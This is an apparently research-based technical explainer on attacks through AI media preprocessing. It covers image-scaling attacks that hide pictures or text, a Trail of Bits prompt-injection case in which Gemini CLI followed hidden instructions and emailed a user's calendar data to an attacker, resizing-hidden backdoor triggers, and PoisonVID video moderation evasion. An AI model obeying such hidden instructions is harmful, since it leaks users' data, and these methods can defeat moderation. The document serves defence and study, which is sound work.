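Deleting every metadata field still leaves some information about the camera in the pixels. JPEG compression leaves faint patterns in small blocks of the image, sharpening alters edges, and lenses and sensors add their own blur and noise. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that such traces affect which pictures an encoder treats as similar. An encoder can therefore group photos partly by camera even if it never received any EXIF tags.

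*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026), by the same team, argues that encoders learn these traces because the traces help to predict what a picture shows. In a large training set of web images, for example, football photos tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. A trace of the lens is therefore a clue to the subject, and it is easier to learn than what a football match looks like.

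To test this, the team recompressed the photos in ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, with 22 JPEG settings. They assigned each class one of the settings and varied the share of photos that used it, from none to all, with random settings for the rest. The larger this share, the better the trained encoder could identify JPEG settings. It also became better at identifying the camera maker, which the experiment had not linked to the classes. When the share was large, the encoder was worse at recognising objects in the original test photos but better on test photos with the same link between class and setting. A developer who tests on pictures prepared like the training data could therefore mistake reliance on JPEG settings for better object recognition.

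A second experiment used camera settings. About 40 million images in the web collection Re-LAION-2B still have EXIF tags, and the team drew three sets of 6.4 million from them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between camera settings and caption topics was 0.166 in one set, 0.255 (the natural level) in another and 0.396 in the third. The type of camera interfered most with encoders trained on the set with the strongest link.

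Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies. One randomly changes colours, removes colour or blurs pictures during training. The other adds a small layer to a finished encoder and trains that layer to make the JPEG setting hard to predict. The table shows results for an encoder trained on ordinary ImageNet photos. Its last three rows show how much accuracy changes, in percentage points, depending on whether the right or the wrong comparison pictures share the test picture's trace.

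| Measure | No remedy | Changed training pictures | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the JPEG setting | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Identifies the camera maker | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Recognises the object | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Shift caused by JPEG setting | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Shift caused by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Shift caused by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

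Even with both remedies together, the JPEG setting can be identified more often than the 16.7% expected from random guessing among the six settings. According to the paper's summary, performance on other tasks does not fall, but here object recognition drops by 1.7 points. That loss is worth accepting if a service receives photos from many kinds of camera.

The shifts without a remedy are also small, so an attacker who recompresses a photo would rarely change an ordinary encoder's answer. Poisoning is more worrying, because someone who supplies training pictures could deliberately create a strong link that reviewers wouldn't see. The study had no attacker, but its controlled experiment shows that the mechanism works when the link is strong enough.

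Re-saving every upload with the same settings doesn't erase older traces. The team also trained an encoder on generated pictures, which had never passed through a camera and all had the same compression. This encoder was about as sensitive to JPEG settings and resizing as one trained on real photos, probably because the image generator had learned to reproduce the traces in its training data.

Other developers want a model to learn these traces. In *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained a network on real photographs to predict 14 EXIF tags, such as camera model, flash and focal length. For numerical tags, the network predicted which of two photos had the higher value. The team cut each photo into patches, discarded their positions and filtered out everything except fine detail, so that the network would learn about cameras rather than what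 the photos showed. A second step models the features this network extracts from real photographs and flags pictures that don't fit.

The detector needs the tags only for training and afterwards classifies images by their pixels, so adding a false camera model to a generated picture's tags doesn't affect the result. Zhong and colleagues report that it also works after common changes to an image. It should still process the original upload if possible, because shrinking a picture can remove the fine detail it relies on.

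### Forged fields and signed records

Changing an ordinary metadata field takes no special skill. *image metadata*, a free plugin by alexeiskachykhin, lets users of the note-taking app Obsidian edit the descriptions in JPEG, PNG and WebP files. Other common programs can edit the capture time, location and camera model. An expense service that accepts a receipt because its EXIF date falls within a business trip relies on a value that the claimant can type in. Fraud checks that look for the name of an editing program have the same weakness, since a fraudster can delete the name.

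C2PA, a standard for signed provenance records, makes changes detectable. The record can list the camera or program that made a picture and any later edits. It includes a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the file's content, and the maker signs the record with a private key. If someone alters the picture, the hash no longer matches, and without the key they can't sign a corrected record in the maker's name. Protectstar notes that OpenAI began experimenting with C2PA for generated images in early 2024.

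Removing a signed provenance record is much easier than forging one. Taking a screenshot removes it, as do many programs that re-encode images, so a missing record doesn't help determine whether a picture is real or generated. A valid record shows who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since, but the signer can still be wrong. In 2025 Nikon revoked its camera certificates after a photographer found that the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture from another source.

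Medical scans need the same protection. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Mirsky and colleagues added and removed signs of lung cancer in DICOM scans. They concluded that encryption and digital signatures were the best defence. A signature would expose such a change, but it wouldn't correct a header that was already wrong when the hospital signed it, like the one Avelar simulated.

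### Where location data ends up

An example in MarkItDown's *LLM integration* prints a photo's coordinates to four decimal places directly above a description written by an OpenAI model. That is precise to within about 11 metres from north to south, enough to pick out a house. If the application logs that text or adds it to a later prompt, the log or prompt will also contain the location. Imperva captured network traffic in which OpenClaw passed a shared location to an outside model provider. An application that sends original photo files to such a provider also sends any GPS tags in them.

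Training sets can keep locations for much longer. Stojnić and colleagues studied camera settings and did not count GPS tags in their 40 million images, though some probably have them. Text fields can leak other secrets. Stable Diffusion can save the user's prompt as plain text in the image file, and Protectstar warns that metadata sometimes contains internal server paths.

The application should therefore delete GPS tags before it writes logs, queues a job or sends data to another company. Deleting them only from the copy the model receives isn't enough if the original stays in storage. A street sign or well-known building in the photo can still reveal where someone took it.

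### A rule for each field

Before deleting metadata, a service should check any signed record and save the result separately, because re-encoding the picture breaks or removes the record. It can then load the picture in the usual order.

| Field | Rule | How to apply it | What deletion costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Use, then delete | Turn the pixels once | If deleted too early, the model may get a sideways picture |
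| Colour profile | Use, then delete | Convert the pixels to sRGB | If deleted too early, colours shift |
| Caption, comment, keywords | Delete unless the task needs them | Limit their length and pass them as untrusted data, separate from the user's words | Search terms, credits and descriptions for blind users |
| Capture time | Verify | Compare it with the upload time and other records | The order in which someone took the photos |
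| GPS position | Delete by default | If the task needs a place, ask the user and round to two decimals, about 1 km | Maps and search by place |
| Camera and software names | Delete | Never treat them as proof | A weak clue in fraud checks |
| Embedded preview picture | Delete | Make a new one from the final pixels, since the old one may show parts the user cropped out | Almost nothing |
| Signed provenance record | Verify, and keep it with the original | Check the signature, the hash and whether the signer is trusted | Evidence of origin and edits |
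| Medical scan header | Verify | Recalculate coverage from the position of each slice | Scale, position and the link to the patient |

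## Resizing: images that change when they shrink

An image can turn into a different picture when the pipeline shrinks it, even if it is upright, opaque and free of metadata. Image-scaling attacks work because several common resizing methods never read most of the original's pixels. An attacker who knows which pixels a method reads can hide a second picture in them, and at full size those pixels may look like only faint specks. Video frame selection and audio resampling also discard data and carry similar risks.

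### Four ways to shrink a picture

A resampling method calculates each pixel of the small picture from nearby pixels of the large one. Nearest-neighbour resampling copies the closest pixel. Bilinear resampling averages the closest 2×2 pixels, giving closer ones more weight. Bicubic resampling uses the closest 4×4 pixels, with weights from a cubic curve that dips slightly below zero to keep edges sharp. Area resampling divides the large picture into blocks, one for each pixel of the small picture, and takes the plain average of each block.

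Nearest-neighbour resizing can shrink a row of eight pixels to two by keeping only the third and seventh. If all eight are light grey, with the value 200, the result is 200 and 200. If an attacker sets the third and seventh to 0, the result is 0 and 0, so the small row is black even though six of the eight original pixels haven't changed. Area averaging, which takes the mean of each half, returns (200 + 200 + 0 + 200)/4 = 150 for both, a slightly darker grey than the original.

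| Method | Pixels read in each group of four | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | The third | 0 |
| Bilinear | The second and third | 100 |
| Bicubic | All four | 88 |
| Area | All four | 150 |

Bicubic resampling reads all four pixels and still gives a darker result than bilinear. A common version gives the two middle pixels weights of 9/16 each and the outer two −1/16 each, so one black pixel in the middle removes more than half the brightness. An attacker therefore looks for pixels with large weights as well as pixels the method skips.

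The share of an image's pixels that these methods read falls with the square of the reduction factor. Nearest neighbour reads one pixel in 400 when it shrinks a picture from 4,480 to 224 pixels per side, or 50,176 out of about 20 million. The bilinear and bicubic versions in the table would read at most 1% and 4%.

The attacker can also choose a picture size that makes the resizer easier to control. In their 2023 paper on detecting these attacks, Quiring and colleagues point out that OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbour resampling whenever they shrink a picture by an odd whole-number factor, because each sampling point then falls exactly on a pixel and the neighbouring pixels get no weight. For a model that takes pictures of 224 pixels per side, the attacker can use one of 1,120 pixels per side. The resizer shrinks it fivefold, so only one pixel in 25 affects the result.

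### Calculating the hidden picture

Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). In their best-known example, a picture of sheep becomes a picture of a wolf when it shrinks. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) reproduces this example.

The attacker starts with a large source image S and a small target image T, and looks for the smallest change Δ that solves

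minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first expression adds up the squared changes to all pixels, so minimising it keeps the result close to the source. The condition requires every pixel of the shrunken image to be within ε of the target. Each pixel of S + Δ must also stay between 0 and 255.

Standard software can solve this because resizing is linear, meaning each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels. The shrunken image is L(S + Δ)R, where the fixed matrices L and R hold the weights. Libraries commonly shrink an image horizontally and then vertically. The attack reverses this order and solves many small problems, one for each column and then one for each row, in every colour channel.

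A single output pixel shows why some methods are much easier to attack. Suppose it is a weighted sum with weights wᵢ, and the attacker wants to change it by d. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the smallest change to input pixel i is

Δᵢ = d × wᵢ / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

With nearest neighbour, only one pixel changes, by d. With area averaging, all n weights are 1/n, and the formula gives Δᵢ = d for every pixel. The smallest change that turns a grey block black therefore paints the whole block black, which anyone can see.

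The attacker only needs to know the resampling method and the size of the shrunken picture. Each setting has only a few commonly used values, and Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019 how to find a service's settings by sending it test images.

### Why some libraries resist

In 2020, Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to two numbers. The scaling ratio β is the large picture's side length divided by the small one's. The kernel width σ is the number of source pixels in each direction that the method can use for one output pixel. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

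r = (σ/β)².

A method with a fixed kernel width therefore skips pixels once the ratio exceeds that width. This can cause aliasing, in which samples too far apart to capture fine detail form a false pattern, such as the ripples on a striped shirt on television. An image-scaling attack creates such a pattern deliberately. The usual remedy, anti-aliasing, widens the kernel as the ratio grows.

Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries, in versions from 2019, and found these kernel widths.

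| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos (a sharper relative of bicubic) | 8 | Not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Two programs can both use "bilinear" resizing, yet one can be much easier to attack than the other. When Pillow shrinks a picture to a twentieth of its side length, its bilinear method combines pixels from a window 40 pixels wide, while OpenCV's still uses only a 2-by-2 block.

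The team then attacked 600 ImageNet photos at ratios from 2 to 10. The shrunken pictures almost always fooled the image recogniser VGG19, whichever library produced them. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear method. Hiding the change from people was much harder. Thirty-six volunteers looked at attack images and named what they could see. Above a ratio of 5, they missed the hidden picture in most images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. They noticed it every time in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, a protection that Pillow's nearest-neighbour method lacks.

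Quiring and colleagues also designed two new attacks for area averaging. The first spread the change over every pixel in a block, while the second changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the intended small picture, but left it visible in the large one. Even the second usually had to alter about half of the pixels, and always at least 28%.

Attacks came closer to succeeding when the attacker could choose a source picture that resembled the target. On a common scale of image similarity, 25 decibels or more means a close match, and the team counted anything below 15 as a failed attack. With such sources, one attack on area averaging averaged 16 decibels. The team could still see the target in every picture, so area averaging resisted the attack, but hiding only a small or faint detail would be easier.

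### Hiding a trigger in training data

An attacker can use the same technique to hide a trigger in training pictures. A poisoned picture might contain a small black square that teaches the model to answer "speed limit" whenever the square appears. A careful reviewer would notice the square in the training data, but an image-scaling attack hides it until the training software shrinks the picture. After training, the attacker can use a visible square, such as a sticker on a real sign, because nobody is reviewing the pictures the model receives.

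In the 2023 study, the trigger covered 225 pixels, less than half a percent of the shrunken image. When the trigger appeared only after shrinking, a model trained to react to it put the attacker's class among its top five guesses for about 78% of the pictures. A reviewer who looks at the shrunken pictures that the model trains on can avoid being misled.

### Hidden instructions in commercial assistants

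When the target is a chatbot, the hidden picture can contain text. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes a test on Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the command line. A user uploaded a harmless-looking image. When the software shrank the image, instructions appeared, and the model followed them. It used Zapier, a service that connects apps, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address.

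The attack relied on the assistant's permission to act as well as the resizer's weakness. The researchers had connected Zapier using its default configuration, which set Gemini CLI to trust every request to the service, so the assistant sent the data without asking the user to confirm. The command line also showed no preview where the user could have noticed the text.

Image-scaling attacks also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Genspark (an AI assistant from another company) and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture but sent the model the shrunken one, so even a careful user would not have seen what the model received. Trail of Bits describes data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI. In tests of the other products, hidden text reached the model, and the damage would depend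 on what each product could do.

To hide the text until a bicubic resizer shrank the picture, the researchers chose a picture with large dark areas, where differences between shades are hard to see at full size. They then brightened the pixels that the resizer weights most heavily. After shrinking, the area around the letters turned red and the letters stayed black. The company also released Anamorpher, a free program that creates such images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizers.

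Each product needed its own version of the image because libraries implement the same resizing method differently. The researchers identified the resizer by sending test pictures of checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges. They could usually tell the method, and often the library, from the blurring, bright halos and false patterns in the result.

The post shows that well-known products had the weakness in August 2025, but it gives no success rates, includes no response from Google, and doesn't show whether the attack still works. A newer model might be less likely to follow the text, even if the resizer still revealed it. Imperva's failed attempt to inject instructions into Gemini 3.1 Pro through an image's pixels suggests this, though Imperva tested a different assistant. An operator can check whether a particular product is vulnerable by repeating the test with a harmless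 instruction.

### Working out a service's settings

*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure a commercial model's input size by asking it to count squares. Many vision models cut a picture into square patches and convert each patch into a vector. If the lines of a coloured grid fall exactly between patches, each patch contains a single colour and no edge. The model then often miscounts the squares, even when a person could count them at a glance.

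The team drew six-by-six grids and varied the cell size. Claude 3.7's accuracy dropped at cell sizes of 28, 42, 56, 70 and 84 pixels, all multiples of 14, which suggests that it splits images into patches 14 pixels wide. GPT-4.1-mini's drops were 16 pixels apart. The regular spacing also suggests that both models process images at or near their original size, because resizing every image to one fixed size would have disturbed the pattern.

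GPT-4o showed no regular drops, so the team placed the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas. If the service resizes a canvas of side L to a fixed side S and uses patches of side P, the drops should be

T = P × L/S

pixels apart. On a canvas of 448 pixels they were 14 apart, which makes S/P equal to 32. The formula then predicts spacings of 15, 16 and 17 for canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and the results matched.

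This left several possible sizes. To choose between them, the team resized the test pictures to each candidate size before sending them to GPT-4o, then compared its answers with those it gave for the originals. Pictures already at the true size should need no further resizing, so their answers should change least. Resizing to 512 changed the answers clearly less than any other candidate size, which implies patches of 16 pixels. The published settings of the open Qwen models provide a check on the method, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private.

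A full run took about 48,000 queries. Hu and colleagues say that roughly 8,000 would reveal the same pattern and cost $10 to $50. That is cheap for an attacker, but a service could notice one account sending thousands of pictures of coloured grids.

The method supplies one of the two facts that an image-scaling attack needs. The other is the resampling filter, which an attacker could identify with Trail of Bits' test pictures or by trying the few common filters in turn.

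The team used the settings to improve adversarial examples. Adapting the images to GPT-4o's pipeline raised the success rate there from 78.5% to 86.5% and lowered it on Claude 3.7 from 13.5% to 4.5%. Adapting them to Claude's pipeline raised the success rate on Claude only to 18.5%, and the same images still fooled GPT-4o 62.5% of the time. Knowing the settings helps an attacker, but keeping them secret would not have prevented most of these attacks.

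### Different pictures that reach the model as one

Resizing can also erase a difference that people can see. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) presents AliasForge, a program that makes pairs of pictures that have different correct answers to the same question but become identical when shrunk. In one pair, a person counts three marks in the first picture and two in the second, but the model receives the same input for both.

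The program adds a pattern that the resizer cancels out. When an anti-aliased bilinear resizer halves a row of pixels, it calculates each result from four neighbours with the weights 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Start with grey pixels of value 128 and add 20, −60, 60 and −20 to four of them, which gives 148, 68, 188 and 108. The result is

(148 + 3 × 68 + 3 × 188 + 108)/8 = 128,

the same as before. The two neighbouring results, which each use two of the changed pixels, also stay at 128. A person sees fine stripes, and by choosing the rows in which they appear, the program can draw bars or even digits.

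AliasForge produced 45 such pairs for three vision-language models, and the two images in each pair were identical by the time they reached the model. Scores were available for 18 pairs, and in each of these the model scored both images the same. More reasoning or training can't help a model distinguish identical inputs.

Cakiroglu and colleagues also examined 20 combinations of model and picture size, all with bicubic resizing. AliasForge could construct pairs for the 17 that shrank the picture by a factor of 2, 3, 4 or 6. For the other three, with factors of 1.5 and 2.5, it certified that its method could not work. Every resizer that shrinks a picture cancels some patterns, but in these three cases the patterns would have needed larger changes than pixel values from 0 to 255 allow.

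The 85% figure is not the share of services that are vulnerable, because the reduction depends on the size of the uploaded picture, which an attacker can choose, and four of the 20 combinations used sizes that differ from the software's normal behaviour. Excluding the other three combinations, or 15%, does not show that they are safe. The exclusions cover only patterns that cancel exactly on any picture, so a pair that relies on rounding in one particular picture could still exist.

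Ordinary photos are difficult to use. None of 200 benchmark images started at a suitable size. After the team resized them, 48 could carry the pattern at the strength in the example, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight. Saving a finished pair as JPEG can also break the exact match.

Cakiroglu and colleagues built AliasForge to test models and don't report an attack on a deployed service. But an attacker could draw a simple picture with a message in such stripes, so that people could read the message but a moderation model could not. This seems a more realistic danger than altered photos, because the attacker can design the whole picture around the pattern.

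### Choosing a defence

The defence against image-scaling attacks with the strongest evidence is a resizer that uses every pixel, either by area averaging or with proper anti-aliasing. It removes the cause of the attacks and doesn't require anyone to judge which pictures are suspicious. Faint traces of the hidden picture can remain, and Quiring and colleagues found in 2020 that these sometimes led the model to a wrong answer, though not the one the attacker wanted. Changing an existing model's resizer can also reduce accuracy if the model was trained on pictures resized differently.

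Trail of Bits advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing algorithm. That is sensible for the three algorithms its tool attacks, but the company reports no test of area averaging. An operator who controls the resizer should use area averaging or anti-aliasing, but not as the only protection, because neither prevents the erasure that AliasForge exploits. For example, if four pixels each have a value of 200, raising one by 20 and lowering another by 20 leaves their average at 200, so the change disappears when the image shrinks.

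Pixel reconstruction protects an unsafe resizer without replacing it. Before resizing, the software sets each pixel that the resizer would read to the median of its neighbours, excluding any that the attacker could also have targeted. In the 2020 tests, this restored VGG19's original answer for more than 99% of attack images and changed its answer for about 1% of ordinary ones. A faster version, which picks a neighbour at random, kept the right answer for 89% to 98% of ordinary images.

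Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) showed in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* that blocking hidden pictures doesn't fully protect the resizer. Their attack combines the resizer's weakness with adversarial examples. It hides a small, calculated disturbance in the pixels with the most weight, which achieves the same effect on the model with less visible change. The attacker kept an advantage against four of five add-on defences, namely the median filter and three detectors from earlier work. The fifth, a random filter, removed that advantage because on average it gives all pixels equal weight, as area averaging does.

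With 20,000 queries per image and a fixed limit on visible change, an ordinary attack on the small image succeeded 53% of the time. Exploiting an unprotected resizer raised this to 90%, and the median filter brought it down to 67%. The filter is therefore a partial defence, removing about 60% of the attacker's gain. Against a commercial image recognition service from Tencent, exploiting the resizer raised the success rate from 22% to 52%, at a cost of $1.18 per image. Gao and colleagues recommend resizers that are robust by design, but the five defences they tested did not include area averaging.

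Detection is most useful for checking a collection of pictures or finding out who is sending attacks. The hidden pixels are evenly spaced, so they produce peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum. Software can also shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. In 2023, the best frequency method of Quiring and colleagues classified every test picture correctly when the attacker had replaced the whole image. When the attacker had hidden only a small black square, the best method was right about 90% of the time.

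An attacker who knew about the frequency method could add false peaks and reduce its accuracy from 100% to between 50% and 62%, with little loss in the attack's success. Comparing the pixels directly was more robust for whole pictures but weaker for small triggers. The team set its detectors to allow about 1% false alarms, which at a million uploads a day would wrongly flag about 10,000 ordinary pictures. The study excluded attacks like those Gao and colleagues developed.

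Trail of Bits prefers to avoid shrinking images by limiting the dimensions of uploads, and to show users exactly what the model receives. The limit has to be close to the model's input size. vLLM's default limit of about 179 million pixels allows a square picture of 13,377 pixels per side, which a model that takes 224 pixels per side would need shrunk by a factor of nearly 60. A factor of 5 was enough to fool most volunteers. A strict limit also prevents AliasForge's erasure, since the resizer cancels nothing if it doesn't shrink the picture. But a long receipt may be illegible at that size, so the user would have to send it in parts.

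| Defence | Effect on hidden pictures | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area averaging or anti-aliasing | Makes them visible at full size | Erased details, ordinary adversarial examples | Possible loss of accuracy in existing models |
| Median reconstruction | Removes them | Part of the gain from combined attacks | More computation at high ratios |
| Random reconstruction | Removes them | Ordinary adversarial examples | Wrong answers for some ordinary pictures |
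| Detection | Finds nearly all whole pictures, fewer small triggers | Attackers who adapt, combined attacks | False alarms |
| Strict size limit | Leaves no shrinking to exploit | Ordinary adversarial examples | Loss of fine detail |
| Preview of the model's input | Lets the user notice them | Automated uploads, inattentive users | Extra step for the user |

An operator who runs the model can combine several of these with little effort. When a picture arrives, the application should make its opaque copy at the model's input size, using area averaging or anti-aliasing. That copy can then serve as the preview. Some models also cut a picture into tiles and add a thumbnail, so for those models the preview has to include every tile and the thumbnail.

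An application that sends images to another company's model can't choose how that company resizes them, but it can first shrink them safely to a size the company is unlikely to reduce further. It should show the user the copy it sends, because a browser displaying the original would shrink it with its own method and might not reveal the hidden text. A preview doesn't help much if the model follows the hidden instructions before anyone looks, so the assistant should also ask for confirmation before sensitive actions.

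A reviewer can test a resizer without an attack image by filling a large square picture with random black and white pixels, shrinking each side by a factor of 20 and measuring the standard deviation of the resulting pixel values. Area averaging combines 400 pixels into each output pixel, so the result is an almost even grey with a standard deviation of about 6. Nearest neighbour produces black and white specks with a standard deviation of about 128, and a bilinear method with a fixed kernel gives about 64. The test should also include an odd factor such as 21, because the bilinear method is then as easy to control as nearest neighbour.

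## Video and audio: what sampling leaves out

Most programs that prepare a video for a model keep frames at regular intervals and discard the rest, a method called uniform frame sampling. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-minute video at 30 frames a second. A program that keeps 16 of its 3,600 frames, evenly spaced from the first to the last, takes one every 8 seconds. The model doesn't receive the frames in between, which a person watching the video would see.

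### The chance of missing a short clip

Suppose the sampled frames are g seconds apart and a clip lasts d seconds, where d is shorter than g. If the clip's position is random, the sampler misses it with a probability of about

1 − d/g.

If sampled frames are 8 seconds apart, the chance of missing a two-second clip placed at random is 1 − 2/8, or 75%. Sampling one frame a second would catch every such clip, but the model would have to process 120 frames instead of 16 for a two-minute video.

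Each extra frame adds many vectors, called visual tokens, and a language model can accept only a limited number of tokens. A 14 by 14 grid gives 196 tokens per frame. Many video models merge neighbouring tokens into a 7 by 7 grid, which leaves 49. The table shows the trade-off for a two-minute video.

| Frames | Seconds between frames | Chance of missing a two-second clip | Tokens at 49 per frame | Tokens at 196 per frame |
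|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.0 | 75% | 784 | 3,136 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 48% | 1,568 | 6,272 |
| 64 | 1.9 | 0% | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| 120 | 1.0 | 0% | 5,880 | 23,520 |

Sixty-four frames with merged tokens take as much compute as 16 frames with all their tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between sampling more frames and keeping more detail in each one.

The 75% figure applies to an attacker who places the clip at random. Uniform sampling is predictable, so an attacker who knows how many frames the application samples can place the clip between two of them every time. Long videos make this easier. vLLM's default of 32 frames, which helps prevent memory exhaustion, leaves gaps of almost four minutes in a two-hour film.

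### Harmful clips that models did not report

Cao and colleagues attribute missed content to three design flaws. Sparse sampling skips parts of the video, merging tokens blurs small details, and the language model gives too little weight to the image encoder's output. As evidence for the last flaw, they compared a video model with its image encoder. Both did well on harmless videos, but the encoder by itself identified clearly more of the harmful ones.

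The team inserted clips of violence, crime or pornography into 200 ordinary videos in three ways. Frame replacement overwrote four seconds at a random point in the video. A picture-in-picture insert played in the bottom-right corner throughout the video, at a fifth of the frame's width and height. A transparent overlay blended the harmful clip into every frame at 50% opacity. Unlike α-Cloak, the overlay doesn't use an alpha channel, so people and models receive the same pixels.

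The team then asked five models whether each video contained the inserted type of content. The table shows how often the models wrongly answered no, averaged over the three types.

| Model | Four-second replacement | Corner picture | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
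| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Skipped frames can't explain all of these misses. With 16 frames sampled from a two-minute video, a four-second clip falls between sampled frames only about half the time, so the models probably received a harmful frame in many of the cases they missed. The corner picture and the overlay were in every frame. For LLaVA-Video, the omission rate fell below 20% for all three types only when the corner picture reached half the frame's width and height.

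Even a correct "yes" was of limited use to a moderator trying to find the harmful clip. In nine published examples, the team asked the model when the harmful content appeared. Every answer was wrong, and four gave times after the end of the video.

Cao and colleagues suggest choosing frames relevant to the question, checking random frames with an image model, and giving visual information more weight. They didn't test any of these remedies in the study, but they later attacked the first one.

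### Choosing frames by the question

Some newer samplers start with a large pool of candidate frames and keep the most useful ones. Similarity-based sampling removes frames that look alike. Prompt-guided sampling uses a second model to score how well each frame matches the user's question and favours the highest-scoring frames. If a moderator asks about violence, violent frames should score well.

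| Method | Frames it keeps | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One at each fixed interval | Almost none | Misses short events, at predictable positions |
| Similarity-based | Frames that look different from one another | Decoding and comparing many candidates | Ignores the question, so a short event may get only one frame |
| Prompt-guided | Frames that best match the question | Decoding many candidates and scoring each one | An attacker can lower the scores |

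*Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested three prompt-guided samplers with six models and six types of harmful content. Plain frame replacement, which succeeds about 90% of the time against uniform sampling, succeeded only 17% of the time against FRAG, which ranks frames by relevance alone. It succeeded 30% of the time against AKS, which also spreads its choices over the video, and 42% against DKS, which avoids similar frames. With FRAG, VideoLLaMA2 missed 17% of the clips and ShareGPT4Video missed 25%, so their very high omission rates in the first study don't mean they couldn't recognise such content.

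The team then developed PoisonVID, which makes harmful frames look irrelevant to the sampler. A video model describes the harmful clip, and a language model rewrites the description in different words. The attacker keeps five versions and calculates a faint pattern δ to add to every frame of the clip. The calculation aims to

minimise the average of r(f + δ, q),

where r is the relevance score, f is a frame and q is one of the five descriptions. No colour value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker uses a public scoring model and doesn't need to send any queries to the target. On one powerful graphics card, the full calculation takes about eight minutes.

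PoisonVID lowered the scores of harmful frames from between 0.81 and 0.99 to below 0.001. Its average success rate ranged from 84% to 97% across the 18 combinations of sampler and model. In a controlled test, a four-second clip supplied four candidate frames. The AKS sampler kept an average of 1.69 of them before the attack and 0.71 after it. Uniform sampling, which doesn't use the scores, kept an average of 0.92 in both cases.

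Uniform sampling therefore usually included one harmful frame, yet the models still missed 93% to 99% of the clips in the main test. One harmful frame among 32 is rarely enough for these models to detect the harmful content, which is a problem for defences that only try to ensure the sample includes some of it.

Cao and colleagues conclude that PoisonVID works by removing frames from the selection. This explanation fits the results for AKS but not for DKS. The pattern raised the success rate against DKS from 42% to about 90% in the main test, but in controlled tests it removed no harmful frames from DKS's selection. The pattern may also make the remaining frames harder for the video model to recognise.

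Of seven defences tested on one model, combining scores from several models worked best, reducing PoisonVID's success rate from 93% to 78%. A separate harm detector reduced it only to 85%, because it examined the frames the sampler had already chosen.

Re-encoding the video was more effective. In a test with AKS, ordinary compression cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 83%, and shrinking the video to 360 lines cut it to 46%. After shrinking, the sampler kept 1.85 harmful frames, slightly more than the 1.69 it kept from unaltered clips. This suggests the paper is wrong to argue that most of the ranking stays poisoned after shrinking. Many platforms already shrink uploads, so the attack may be much weaker in practice. An attacker could try to design a pattern that survives shrinking, but the team didn't test this.

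The tests used a prompt-guided sampler in place of each model's own and didn't include commercial services, whose published descriptions mention uniform sampling. One of the six models, Qwen3-VL, normally accepts up to 2,048 frames, enough for 34 minutes of video at one frame a second. PoisonVID therefore mainly concerns developers who plan to adopt prompt-guided sampling. Simple frame replacement is a more immediate risk for services that sample sparsely.

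### Filters applied after sampling

Defences against adversarial examples often clean an image before the model receives it. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eleven such filters on frames that a sampler had already chosen. They combined the filters with five models, five attacks and three types of harmful content, using only videos that had fooled the model without a filter.

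In most of the 825 combinations, the models detected fewer than 10% of the harmful videos. Detection averaged 4.9% for attacks designed to keep harmful frames out of the sample and 3.0% for attacks that put harmful content in every frame. The choice of model accounted for 25% of the variation in detection rates, and the choice of filter for only 3%. The filters' small effect is unsurprising, since they look for small artificial disturbances, while most of these attacks insert an ordinary picture that anyone can see.

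A filter designed for video did no better. It estimates how objects move between neighbouring frames, but the sampled frames can be several seconds apart, so the estimate doesn't correspond to any real movement.

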